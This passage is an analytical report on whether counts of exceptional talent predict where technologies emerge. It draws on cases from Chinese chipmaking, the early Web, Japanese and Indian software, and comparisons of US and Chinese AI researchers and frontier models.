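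On the other reading, bottlenecks will persist because a machine's weakest component limits its performance. Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf were world leaders in their fields before EUV work began, and China has no equivalent. Even for DUV, Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the country's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Chinese chip makers have also avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could get ASML's, which deprived Chinese toolmakers of the experience they needed. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three other leading chip companies described the country's equipment industry as "small, fragmented, and weak".

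The published forecasts are less contradictory than they look, since they concern different achievements:

- The government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, and people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.
- The bank UBS expects high-volume production of immersion DUV machines within two to five years but no EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).
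- The AI Futures Project expects EUV machines in large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s.

The last of these comes from a simple calculation. The Shenzhen prototype resembles the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC first used EUV for 5 nm chips in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, and adding that to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. This assumes that China will move at ASML's pace. If it moved twice as fast, the answer would be 2031 or 2032. With only one past case to go on, nobody can say which estimate is right. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, interviewed Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean EUV specialist. He recalls that China announced a less advanced lithography machine some years ago, and he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

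For the rest of this decade, the bottleneck reading is better supported. Insiders' date of 2030 is only for working chips from a prototype, and ASML needed 18 years to get from its own first prototype to commercial production. China will very likely succeed within fifteen or twenty years. But the prototype is weak evidence for the value of large numbers of engineers, because people close to the project say it would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, who learned their trade in the Netherlands.

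### The three questions for each country

Hsu's method roughly ranks these countries by talent produced. The table uses his East Asian rate for Japan, Taiwan and China and his OECD rate for the Netherlands. The US figure is about 10,000.

| | People above Hsu's cutoff | Industrial leadership | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | about 30,000 | memory chips in the 1980s | patient banks, joint research, careful manufacturing |
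| Taiwan | about 6,000 | manufacturing of advanced processors | licensed technology, state money, engineers with American careers |
| Netherlands | about 600 | lithography | American research, German optics, customers' investment |
| China | over 300,000 | none yet at the leading edge | state funds, a very large home market |

The order is almost the reverse of what the talent claim predicts. Taiwan and the Netherlands have the two smallest pools, yet they now control the hardest steps in chip making. The prediction still fails if the rates are changed, since even at the East Asian rate the Netherlands would have fewer than 5,000 people above the line.

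Counting the talent each country employs improves the result for Taiwan, which gained Chang and others from American companies, and for the Netherlands, where ASML hires from all over the world. It still would not put either country ahead of the US. A better count would include everyone who contributes to ASML's machines or TSMC's chips, wherever they live, because the location of the company's headquarters is a poor guide to where those people work. ASML has suppliers in Germany and California as well as the Netherlands, and TSMC's customers design their chips largely in the US.

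Japan is the best case for the weak version of the claim, at least until about 1990. China is the hardest to judge because the US and its allies have kept EUV machines out of the country since 2019. Without that restriction, China might be much closer to TSMC by now. This possibility is a fair defence of the weak version, but not of the strong one.

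## Software and the internet

A new chip factory costs billions of dollars, but a programmer needs little more than a computer. The lack of equipment that held back Japanese meteorologists and Soviet mathematicians should therefore matter less in software than in chips, bombs or weather forecasting, and the number of able people should be a better predictor of where new technology emerges.

Emergence here means invention for the World Wide Web and industrial leadership for the companies that grew up on it.

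### From Geneva to California

Tim Berners-Lee, a British programmer, proposed the Web in March 1989 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, and had it working by the end of 1990. He gave each page an address, created a simple language for writing pages that link to one another, and set rules for how one computer requests a page from another. CERN had many of Europe's leading physicists, but Berners-Lee was not one of them. Like Jack Kilby, who built the first chip, he had no doctorate. The physicists mattered more as users, because they came from many countries, worked on incompatible computers and could not easily find each other's documents.

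The Web runs on the internet, which American researchers had been developing since the late 1960s, at first with military money. In April 1993 CERN gave up its rights to the Web's software, so anyone could build on it for free. That year Marc Andreessen and Eric Bina, at the University of Illinois, released Mosaic, the browser that made the Web popular. Andreessen then moved to California and co-founded Netscape, which investors valued at more than $2 billion when it went public in 1995. Berners-Lee had moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1994.

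Europe had other people who could invent important software. Linus Torvalds wrote the core of the Linux operating system as a student in Helsinki, and Guido van Rossum started the programming language Python in Amsterdam. Both later moved to the US. Yet no European internet company has come close to Google or Amazon in size.

### Money, customers and rules

Winning customers before a competitor does can be very expensive, even though software is cheap to write. Google raised about $25 million of venture capital in 1999 and was profitable by 2001. Amazon had lost a total of nearly $3 billion by the end of 2001, and it survived because investors kept covering its losses. European startups had much less access to this kind of funding.

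The US also had about 120 million internet users in 2000, who mostly shared a language, a currency and a legal system. A website costs almost as much to build for a thousand people as for a hundred million, so a large home market is a great advantage. France had fewer than 10 million internet users, and a French online shop had to translate its pages and learn another country's consumer law to reach more.

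Regulation probably helped too, though less. Section 230 of a 1996 American law protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted, which made sites like YouTube and Facebook much less risky to run. The EU adopted similar but weaker protection in 2000. American companies had taken the lead long before the EU's strict privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, though people often blame that law for Europe's weakness.

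China had a large market and also protected it. It overtook the US in internet users in 2008, and the next year its government blocked Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Google moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong in 2010, after a dispute over censorship and hacking. But Chinese companies were already ahead of American rivals in search and online auctions. Baidu had about twice Google's share of Chinese searches before Google left, and eBay gave up its Chinese auction site in 2006 after losing to Alibaba's Taobao, which charged sellers nothing. Protection therefore explains more of Chinese companies' success in social media than in search or shopping.

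Foreign money and experience were also important in China. The Japanese investor SoftBank put $20 million into Alibaba in 2000, and Yahoo added $1 billion in 2005. Baidu's co-founder Robin Li had studied in the US and worked for an American search company. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, was a former English teacher who had twice failed the university entrance exam, so no count of top scientists would have included him.

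### India's engineers at home and abroad

India trained a great many software engineers without having most of these advantages. In the year to March 2025, its technology industry had revenue of about $283 billion and employed 5.8 million people. Companies such as Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys lead the world in software services, which means writing, testing and maintaining software for other businesses. But India has produced few software products that people use worldwide. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024 with about 183,000 employees, nearly forty times as much per person as the Indian industry. Most of that gap comes from what the companies sell rather than from skill, since Google sells advertising alongside a product it owns, while an Indian services company largely sells its employees' time.

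Software services suited India's circumstances in the 1980s. The country had few computers, high import duties, few local customers for software and almost no venture capital, but foreign companies would pay for English-speaking engineers who earned a fraction of American wages. Contract work also needed very little money to start. The seven founders of Infosys began with about $250 in 1981.

Many of India's best engineers left. *Top Talent, Elite Colleges, and Migration* (2023), by Prithwiraj Choudhury, Ina Ganguli and Patrick Gaule, tracks the top scorers in the 2010 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's most selective engineering colleges. It reports that 36 percent of the top 1,000 and 62 percent of the top 100 had moved abroad. That cohort is too young to explain why the industry specialised in services, but earlier graduates had also left in large numbers.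 Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google both took their first degrees in India.

India is clear evidence against using the number of engineers to predict where frontier technologies emerge. It is weaker evidence against using the number of exceptionally talented people, because India may not have had more of them than the US. Pritchett and Viarengo estimate that India produced fewer than half as many high-scoring mathematics students a year as the US.

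### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project to bring together talented researchers at home and have them build a new kind of computer for AI. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts its cost at 54 billion yen over ten years and its staff at about 100 young engineers. Most were on loan from computer companies. Odagiri (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, considers this arrangement effective for a country where researchers rarely changed employers.

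The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, it can deduce that Ann is Carla's grandparent from the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. A computer can make many such deductions at once, so the researchers designed machines with many processors working in parallel. They aimed for 100 million to 1 billion deductions a second, while an ordinary workstation at the time made about 100,000. They built five parallel machines, along with programs for legal reasoning, biology and proving theorems.

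Treleaven recalls in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that foreign delegations to the project's conference thought it could make Japan the world leader in computer products. Britain and the European Commission set up research programmes in response, and the US spent about $1 billion on one of its own.

The machines failed commercially, mainly because ordinary processors improved so fast that cheap general-purpose workstations soon outperformed them. The project's languages also had to commit to one line of reasoning in order to run many deductions at once, and they could not go back to try another, which removed much of the benefit of using logic. Customers wanted graphical screens and networks, which the project had largely ignored. AI eventually shifted to systems that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules.

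The project's total budget was only about a seventh of what IBM spent on research in 1982 alone, so its results don't show what Japan's best researchers could have done with more money. Odagiri credits the project with spreading new knowledge but doubts that it is a good model for later projects. Its researchers were good enough to worry foreign governments, but counting them would not have shown that they had chosen the wrong approach.

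### Japan's shortage of programmers

Japan's electronics companies needed many thousands of programmers, compared with about a hundred people for the Fifth Generation project. In *Going Soft*, Arora, Branstetter and Drev argue that a shortage of programmers is one reason these companies fell behind American ones in the 1990s. They use patent citations to show that electronic products came to depend more on software. An information technology patent granted in 2003 was about 3.2 times as likely to cite a software patent as one granted in 1990, after allowing for the growing number of software patents.

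American companies then gained most on Japanese ones in computer hardware, where inventions relied most on software. In consumer electronics, where software mattered least, Japan's relative position improved. The strong yen and Japan's financial crash affected every branch of the industry, so they do not easily explain this pattern. Excluding the American companies that went public after Netscape, many of them backed by venture capital, made little difference to the results.

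In 1995 about 68 percent more new workers entered information technology in the US than in Japan. By 2001 the US was adding nearly three times as many as Japan. Most of the growth in this gap came from workers on H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled foreigners temporarily. In some years the US admitted more of these workers than it had new graduates in the field from its own universities.

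Software made up 24 percent of the patents from Japanese companies' American laboratories, compared with 6 percent of the same companies' patents in Japan and 17 percent of American companies' patents in the US. This is good evidence against the explanation that Japanese managers did not appreciate how important software had become. It is weaker evidence for a shortage of programmers in Japan, because a Japanese company might also do its software research in California to be near its software customers and partners.

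### Ding's case for broad engineering education

If Arora and colleagues are right, Japan was shorter of ordinary programmers than of exceptional ones. They think that few of the programmers America recruited from abroad could transform the field themselves, but that they made exceptional programmers more productive by taking on routine work.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding built a general theory around a similar idea in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), a doctoral thesis that became a book in 2024. It deals with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which keep improving and are useful in most industries. Ding argues that a country gains economic leadership when businesses throughout its economy adopt such a technology, which takes many competent engineers. For example, Germany's chemists gave it the dye industry, but the US became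 the leading economy because its mechanical engineers spread machine tools across many industries.

Japan is Ding's example of a country that led in producing a technology but not in using it. Despite its success in memory chips and consumer electronics, its businesses adopted computers more slowly than American ones. Ding attributes much of the difference to education:

- The number of American undergraduate degrees in computer science more than tripled between 1979 and 1989.
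- The University of Tokyo set up a separate computer science department in 1991, 26 years after Stanford.
- In 2007 about 20 percent of American software engineers had a graduate degree, compared with 10 percent in Japan.

In the 1980s many Americans, including President Reagan, worried that Japan was training more engineers than the US. Ding points out that those comparisons left out programmers and other computer specialists, whose numbers in the US roughly doubled between 1970 and 1982. As with Britain's mechanics, a forecaster would have had to know to count these workers.

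The evidence for a large workforce is stronger than the evidence for broad education. Ding uses figures from Arora and colleagues, but he acknowledges that immigration accounts for most of the growing gap they show. Students also choose subjects with good jobs, so some of the growth in American degrees must have resulted from the industry's success. India's millions of engineers did not make it a leader in software products, though Ding's theory is about great powers and adoption rather than products.

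The main objection to using Ding's work to forecast AGI is that he studied a different question. In a 2025 podcast from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, Ding says he wants to explain how technology led to economic leadership. A country could be first to invent AGI and still gain less from it than a rival that used it more widely. Ding accepts that both Japan and the US could either make new inventions in computing or absorb them quickly. His conclusion that the US is better placed than China in AI is also about adoption. So his evidence cannot refute the claim that a small elite decides where a technology is first developed.

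Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) raise other objections in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. David Kang thinks Japan's population was too small for it to overtake the US. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's, with income per head at about 85 percent of the American level. That makes Japan a serious challenger, but overtaking the US would still have required Japanese incomes well above American ones. Daniel Drezner objects that it is hard to know in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding answers that patents can give early signs, because a general-purpose technology appears in patents from many fields.

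### Immigrant inventors and founders

Immigrants were also important at the top of the American workforce. In *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States*, Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues (2022) matched patents to Social Security records. People born in the US usually get a Social Security number when they are young, so an inventor who first got one as an adult is probably an immigrant. Between 1990 and 2016, immigrants were 16 percent of inventors in the US but produced 23 percent of the patents, about one and a half times as many per person as other inventors. According to NBER's *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration*, their patents made up 25 percent of the total market value.

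Some of this advantage may come from where immigrants live. ITIF's *Immigrant Inventors Produce 23 Percent of US Patents* (2023) notes that they are concentrated in innovation hubs. The method probably also misses many people who came as children, such as Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who left Moscow at six. Patents are also a rather poor measure of software, since programmers leave much of their code unpatented.

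Bernstein and colleagues also studied inventors who died early. If an inventor's former collaborators produce much less after the death, the inventor had probably been helping them. Collaborators' output fell more after the deaths of immigrants than after the deaths of other inventors. Including this help, Bernstein and colleagues attribute 36 percent of American innovation to immigrants. Without immigration, innovation might have fallen by less than 36 percent, because other people might have filled some of the same jobs. Soviet mathematicians, for example, seem to have taken some jobs that others would have filled.

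Immigrants also started many of the companies. In *America's New Immigrant Entrepreneurs* (2007), Vivek Wadhwa, AnnaLee Saxenian and colleagues found that about a quarter of the engineering and technology companies started in the US between 1995 and 2005 had at least one immigrant founder. In Silicon Valley, where about a third of residents were born abroad, the share was 52 percent. These figures overstate immigrants' role somewhat, because a company with one immigrant among four founders counts as much as one founded only by immigrants. But two of the most important early internet companies had immigrant founders, Yahoo with Jerry Yang, born in Taiwan, and eBay with Pierre Omidyar, born in Paris.

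### Where new technologies start within the US

These people could have settled anywhere in the country, so the pattern within the US shows how closely new technologies follow educated people. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024) searched about three million patents by American inventors for phrases not in use before 1970. They used Wikipedia to pick out the 1,286 phrases that describe technologies. For each one, they identified the "pioneer locations", the urban areas that together had at least half of the early patents.

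For the 276 technologies that came up most often when company executives talked to investors, such as smartphones, cloud computing and machine learning, Silicon Valley accounted for 29 percent of the pioneer locations and the big cities between Boston and Washington for 28 percent. The top five urban areas had 42 percent of the patents mentioning these technologies, while the top five for college graduates had only 22.5 percent of the graduates. Areas with more graduates and more university research produced more of the early patents per head. Education therefore helps predict where a technology will start, but a count of graduates would greatly underestimate the leading regions.

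Kalyani and colleagues used 51 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 to estimate how long a pioneer location keeps its advantage after a technology emerges. They put it at about 45 years for highly skilled jobs and about 31 for low-skilled ones. The 45-year figure comes from extending a straight line well beyond the data, which has little on technologies more than 30 years old. Jobs using a technology spread fairly quickly, while jobs developing and producing it mostly stay near where it began. This supports Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and using it.

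The study covers only patents by inventors in the US, so it cannot be used to compare countries. Even if a technology first worked in Geneva, its pioneer locations in the study would all be American.

### Talent and the other causes compared

Nobody has a good count of the world's best programmers in 1990. The US almost certainly employed the most, though Europe and India had trained many of them. The Web was invented in Europe, but the US led in building an industry on it, with China second by the 2010s. A count of where the best programmers worked would have correctly predicted which country led the industry. It would have been wrong about where the Web was invented, but a single invention by one person is partly luck. The US also had more venture capital and the largest market, so its success is weak evidence that talent was the cause.

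A comparison of China and India is more useful, because both had huge populations and many engineers. China has its own search engines, social networks and online shops, while Indians mostly use Google, YouTube and WhatsApp. India lost more of its top engineers and blocked far fewer American services. But in 2010 China also had about five times as many internet users and more than three times the income per head, so its companies had far more customers to compete for.

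## Where the top AI researchers train and work

AI researchers are easier to count than the programmers and physicists of earlier decades because many of them publish papers that list where they work. Three studies since 2019 have used these papers to compare countries. In the latest, China overtook the US as the country where most of the leading researchers work, although the US still attracts far more of them from abroad.

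### Counting conference authors

All three studies sample researchers with papers at NeurIPS, an annual machine-learning conference that accepted about a fifth of submissions in 2019. The first in the series, *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), came from MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that closed in 2025. It records where 675 authors from the 2019 conference earned their first degree, attended graduate school and worked. It counts researchers as talent produced by the country of their first degree and employed by the country where they work.

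Both are approximations. A Chinese citizen who goes to college in Ohio counts as talent produced by the US. Graduate students count as working where they study, and they made up about a third of the American total in 2019. (MacroPolo estimated that sending home all international students would remove over 60 percent of the students and nearly 20 percent of the whole pool.)

MacroPolo repeated the study with the 2022 conference. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China then used the 2025 conference for the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. Their sample was much larger, with more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors. The table gives percentages of the authors sampled, except in the last row:

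| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29 | 46 | 57 |
| First degree in the US | 20 | 18 | 13 |
| Working in China | 11 | 27 | 41 |
| Working in the US | 59 | 46 | 34 |
| Share of those with Chinese first degrees who work in China | 34 | 57 | 69 |

Most of the 2019 figures come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and the American 18 percent comes from OODA Loop's summary of the 2022 study. Sheehan and Zhuang report that the US employed 42 percent of the talent in 2022 and China 28 percent, instead of 46 and 27 percent. With their figures, America's later decline is smaller but still a decline.

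The US share of NeurIPS authors fell between 2022 and 2025, but the number working in the US probably grew by more than half, because the conference accepted about 2,700 papers in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025. The number working in China roughly tripled.

China produced one and a half times as many top AI researchers as the United States in 2019 and more than four times as many in 2025. The 2025 ratio is about the same as the ratio of the two populations, and far below the thirty to one that Hsu's estimate implies. Since the populations hardly changed in those six years, the increase must come mostly from education, opportunity and more people choosing to work on AI.

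In its 2020 study, MacroPolo also considered what would happen if the US withdrew the visas and residence rights of every researcher with a Chinese first degree, and all of them went home. The US would lose 29 percent of its top AI researchers, and its lead over China would shrink by two thirds. Applied to the 2019 shares, this change would leave the US with about 42 percent of top researchers and China with 28 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang report the same shares for 2022, although no such expulsion took place and China had narrowed the gap mostly with new researchers.

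### Produced, employed, gained and kept

China produces far more top AI researchers than any other country and employs slightly more. The US has the largest net gain from migration, at 2,145 researchers in the 2025 sample, while China has a net loss of 1,729. The US also has the highest retention rate, as 89 percent of the researchers with American first degrees work in the US. The equivalent figures are 77 percent for South Korea, 69 percent for China and 60 percent for Europe.

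The migration figures compare where people took their first degree with where they work now, so they are not limited to moves made in 2025, and some of the moves may have happened decades ago. The figures also add no new information, because they can be calculated from the first two measures. About 34 percent of the sample worked in the US and about 13 percent had taken their first degree there. In a sample of roughly 10,270, that difference is the gain of 2,145 people that Ma and Yang report.

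Retention does help explain why China's share of employed top AI talent rose. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that the share went from 27.1 to 40.6 percent. If China had produced more researchers but kept the same proportion of them as in 2022, its share would have risen by about 6 points. If it had kept a larger proportion without producing more, its share would have risen by 5 to 6 points. The two changes therefore contributed about equally, and the remaining point or two comes from keeping a larger proportion of a larger number of researchers.

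Foreigners contributed very little to China's rise. About 97 percent of the sampled authors working in China earned their first degree there. In the US, only about 35 percent had an American first degree, slightly more than in 2019. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 38 percent of the top researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, and Ma and Yang found that this share had risen another 4 points by 2025. Even inside the US, therefore, top AI researchers with Chinese degrees probably outnumber those with American ones.

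Few researchers move from the US to China. For every researcher with an American first degree who worked in China in 2025, 30 with Chinese first degrees worked in the US, down from 46 in 2022. Lee Kuan Yew expected China to rely on its own people and the US to draw on the whole world. That still describes AI research fairly well, except that the US now draws on China more than on anywhere else.

### Chinese researchers already in the US

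To test whether a fall in the American share could reflect Chinese researchers going home, Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at American institutions. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. Among those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were still in doctoral or postdoctoral positions. With only 100 people, the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent.

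China's retention therefore rose mainly because newer researchers never left. The follow-up study cannot show whether the US is still attractive to someone finishing a first degree in Beijing today, because everyone in it had already moved by 2019. Researchers who already have a job in the US, and perhaps a house and children in school there, are also easier to keep than new ones are to attract.

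The ten who went to China were an unusually influential group. One was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and founded the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2023. Another started a company, two took senior positions at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. A stay rate gives a founder's departure the same weight as anyone else's. Similarly, the eight people who left Shockley's laboratory and started Fairchild would hardly have changed the number of physicists in California.

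Figures for doctorates in all sciences also show little sign of an exodus. The National Science Board's *STEM Talent* (2026) gives the share of foreign graduates on temporary visas who were still living in the US in early 2023:

| | Doctorates from 2012–14 | Doctorates from 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 68% | 73% |
| China | 85% | 83% |
| India | 75% | 86% |
| South Korea | 45% | 50% |
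| Computer and mathematical sciences, all countries | 76% | 75% |

The plans of later graduates are harder to interpret. Among Chinese citizens, the share who intended to stay in the US fell from 83 percent of those graduating in 2012–15 to 79 percent in 2020–23, but the share with a definite job or research position there rose from 49 to 60 percent. These figures predate the visa changes of 2025 and 2026.

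China overtook the US in the number of science and engineering doctorates awarded in 2019. It awarded 53,400 in 2022, compared with 44,700 in the US, and India awarded 22,500 in 2021. Relative to population, the US still awards more than three times as many as China. However, 39 percent of US doctorates in these fields in 2023 went to people on temporary visas. If the proportion was similar in 2022, about 27,000 went to citizens and permanent residents, roughly half of China's total.

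Doctorate counts are a poor guide to AI talent. They cover fields from agriculture to physics, and the Chinese figures include computer science under engineering, so there is no separate total to compare with the American one. They also give every degree equal weight, which the NeurIPS studies are meant to avoid.

### Visas and exit permits

The number of top researchers a country employs can change quickly if governments change migration rules. In September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation setting a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026) reports that a federal judge in Boston struck down the fee in June 2026. In August the Department of Homeland Security proposed another fee. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge companies $103,265 for each visa petition that falls under the annual cap, even if the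 applicant has an advanced degree from an American university. Universities and some nonprofit and government research organisations would not have to pay.

The largest AI companies pay their best researchers so much that they could easily afford the fee. It would be a bigger problem for startups, and for companies hiring the ordinary programmers who, according to Arora and colleagues, make exceptional ones more productive.

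Restrictions on students probably matter more for the NeurIPS counts. MacroPolo found that most foreign researchers at American institutions first came for graduate school. Ma and Yang think more Chinese graduate students now stay in China because of tighter US visa rules and because China has more good jobs in AI. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Damien Ma describes the shift as a combination of push and pull. There is no good estimate of how much each contributed. This matters for policy because the US could reverse its visa rules but not the growth of China's AI industry.

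China has introduced a new visa for scientists and generous research grants in the past two years to recruit researchers from abroad, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Most authors in the 2025 sample had chosen their jobs before these measures could have much effect, so the tiny number of foreigners among them is not yet evidence that the policy has failed.

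The Chinese government has also made it harder for its own experts to leave. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) summarises Bloomberg reports based on unnamed sources. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. By late September, the reports said, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed it too, even for a short holiday. New rules in force since 15 September let officials stop people from leaving if their departure could endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

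These controls may raise China's retention rate without making the country more attractive to work in. They could also backfire, because they give ambitious students a reason to leave before becoming important enough to need permission, and give Chinese researchers in California a reason not to return.

### Researchers whom the conference misses

China's lead in talent employed is less certain than the change since 2022. The 2022 study used a small random sample. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the 2025 study covers authors with full career histories, taken from profiles they fill in themselves on OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions. Ma and Yang processed the profiles with AI tools and had people check the results. If authors in one country fill in their profiles more completely than those in another, the countries'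 shares will be wrong.

China leads the US by 6.4 points in the sample, which covers 40 percent of all authors. By a rough calculation, the two countries would be level if the US led by a little over 4 points among the other 60 percent, which would not take a very large bias in the sample. But for the 2022 shares to still hold in 2025, about 55 percent of the missing authors would have to work in the US and only 18 percent in China, which is hard to believe.

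A separate analysis by AI World covers author affiliations on every accepted paper, so it avoids relying on incomplete career histories. AI World lists Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs, which is at least consistent with a close contest.

A more serious weakness is that leading AI companies publish much less than universities. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size and training methods secret, partly because of competition. Google ranked first in the 2022 NeurIPS study, but by 2025 the top three institutions were, in order, Peking University, Tsinghua University and KAIST in South Korea. Google still makes some of the best models, so its lower rank is more likely due to what it publishes and how fast the universities have grown than to a loss of talent.

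If the sample represents all the authors, about 1,600 more of them work in China than in the US. The US would be ahead if American companies employed more than 1,600 more unpublished researchers of the same standard than Chinese companies do. That is quite possible, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together employ many thousands of technical staff. Chinese companies have unpublished researchers too, but some of these companies are more open about their methods. Alibaba's Qwen team, for example, wrote one of the top papers at the 2025 conference.

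Academics in China and the United States also have different reasons to publish. The China Computer Federation, a professional society, puts NeurIPS in its top category of conferences, and many Chinese universities use its list when awarding degrees and hiring or promoting staff. American students also need good papers, but many can leave for companies that would prefer them not to publish. A Chinese researcher may therefore be more likely to appear in the count than an equally good American one.

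Ma and Yang call NeurIPS authors the "Navy Seals" of AI, but the conference has become much less exclusive, accepting about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. A student who contributed to a paper also counts as much as the person who led it. A stricter cutoff could change the ranking. MacroPolo (2019) found that researchers born in China did about 9 percent of the most elite work at the 2018 conference but about 25 percent of the work in the next tier. That gap may have closed since, but if it hasn't, China's lead in 2025 would be smaller or absent among the very best researchers, who matter most to the talent claim.

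The best conference authors are not necessarily the people who can build a frontier model. NeurIPS papers cover a wide range of topics, including theory with no immediate use. Training a frontier model also takes engineers who can keep thousands of chips running together for months and people who can choose and clean enormous amounts of data, and many of them rarely write papers. Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018, had no doctorate, and OpenAI published the paper on its own website, not at a conference. However, eight Google researchers did present the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, at NeurIPS in 2017. A count of that year's authors would have included them, but it would not have shown which company or country would use the transformer most successfully.

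## Which countries build the leading AI models

So far, American companies have used the transformer most successfully. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third among AI models, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among these three companies. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but these are some months behind the leading American models.

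Emergence here means industrial leadership. The question is which country's companies make frontier models, those among the most capable in existence at their release.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one index. Every model at the top of that index between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the US. Chinese models reached the same scores an average of seven months after American models, and the gap was always between four and 14 months.

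Two newer estimates come from Epoch AI, and one of them, in *Leading AI companies*, covers hacking skills. A third comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Source and period | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
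| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | open-weight and closed models on hacking | 6–7 months |

The gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the skill being tested. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Analysts quoted in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could narrow the gap to weeks. Four days later, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported a British and American government test in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on hacking tasks, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

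The gap looks much smaller in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), which found that Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. Stanford's index has usually taken this comparison from a website where people choose between two anonymous answers and models are rated much as chess players are. With ratings around 1,500, a lead of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, so people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. That is a small advantage in ordinary conversation, but it is weak evidence of how the models compare on difficult work.

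In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that the gap could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a better model's answers).

### Why China released more models

China is ahead by another measure. Akimitsu counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, 79 of them from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones.

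The word "frontier" is misleading here. Akimitsu took the data from Epoch AI but does not define the term. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), a frontier model is one whose training compute (the total arithmetic done to train it) ranked in the top ten when it came out. It is hard to see how 164 models could have met that standard in one year, because the whole top ten would have had to change about 16 times.

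The sample is more likely to be Epoch AI's broader group of "large-scale" models, which took at least 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. Training on that scale costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026). Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used 660 times the threshold amount of computation. Many companies that could not afford to train a model like GPT-5 can therefore still train one that qualifies.

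The order reverses under a stricter standard, with the US ahead of China. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* counts only "notable" models, such as those that set a record or attract many citations, and gives 59 for the US and 35 for China in 2025. The Next Web (2026) reports 50 and 30 from the same year's index, almost the same ratio.

These results are compatible because a country's model count rises with its number of capable companies, but it needs only one company to be first. Ten new Chinese models, each six months behind the best model, would raise China's count by ten without changing who leads. Gul points out that dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi. This makes China less dependent on any single company, but it spreads the country's chips and researchers across many similar projects.

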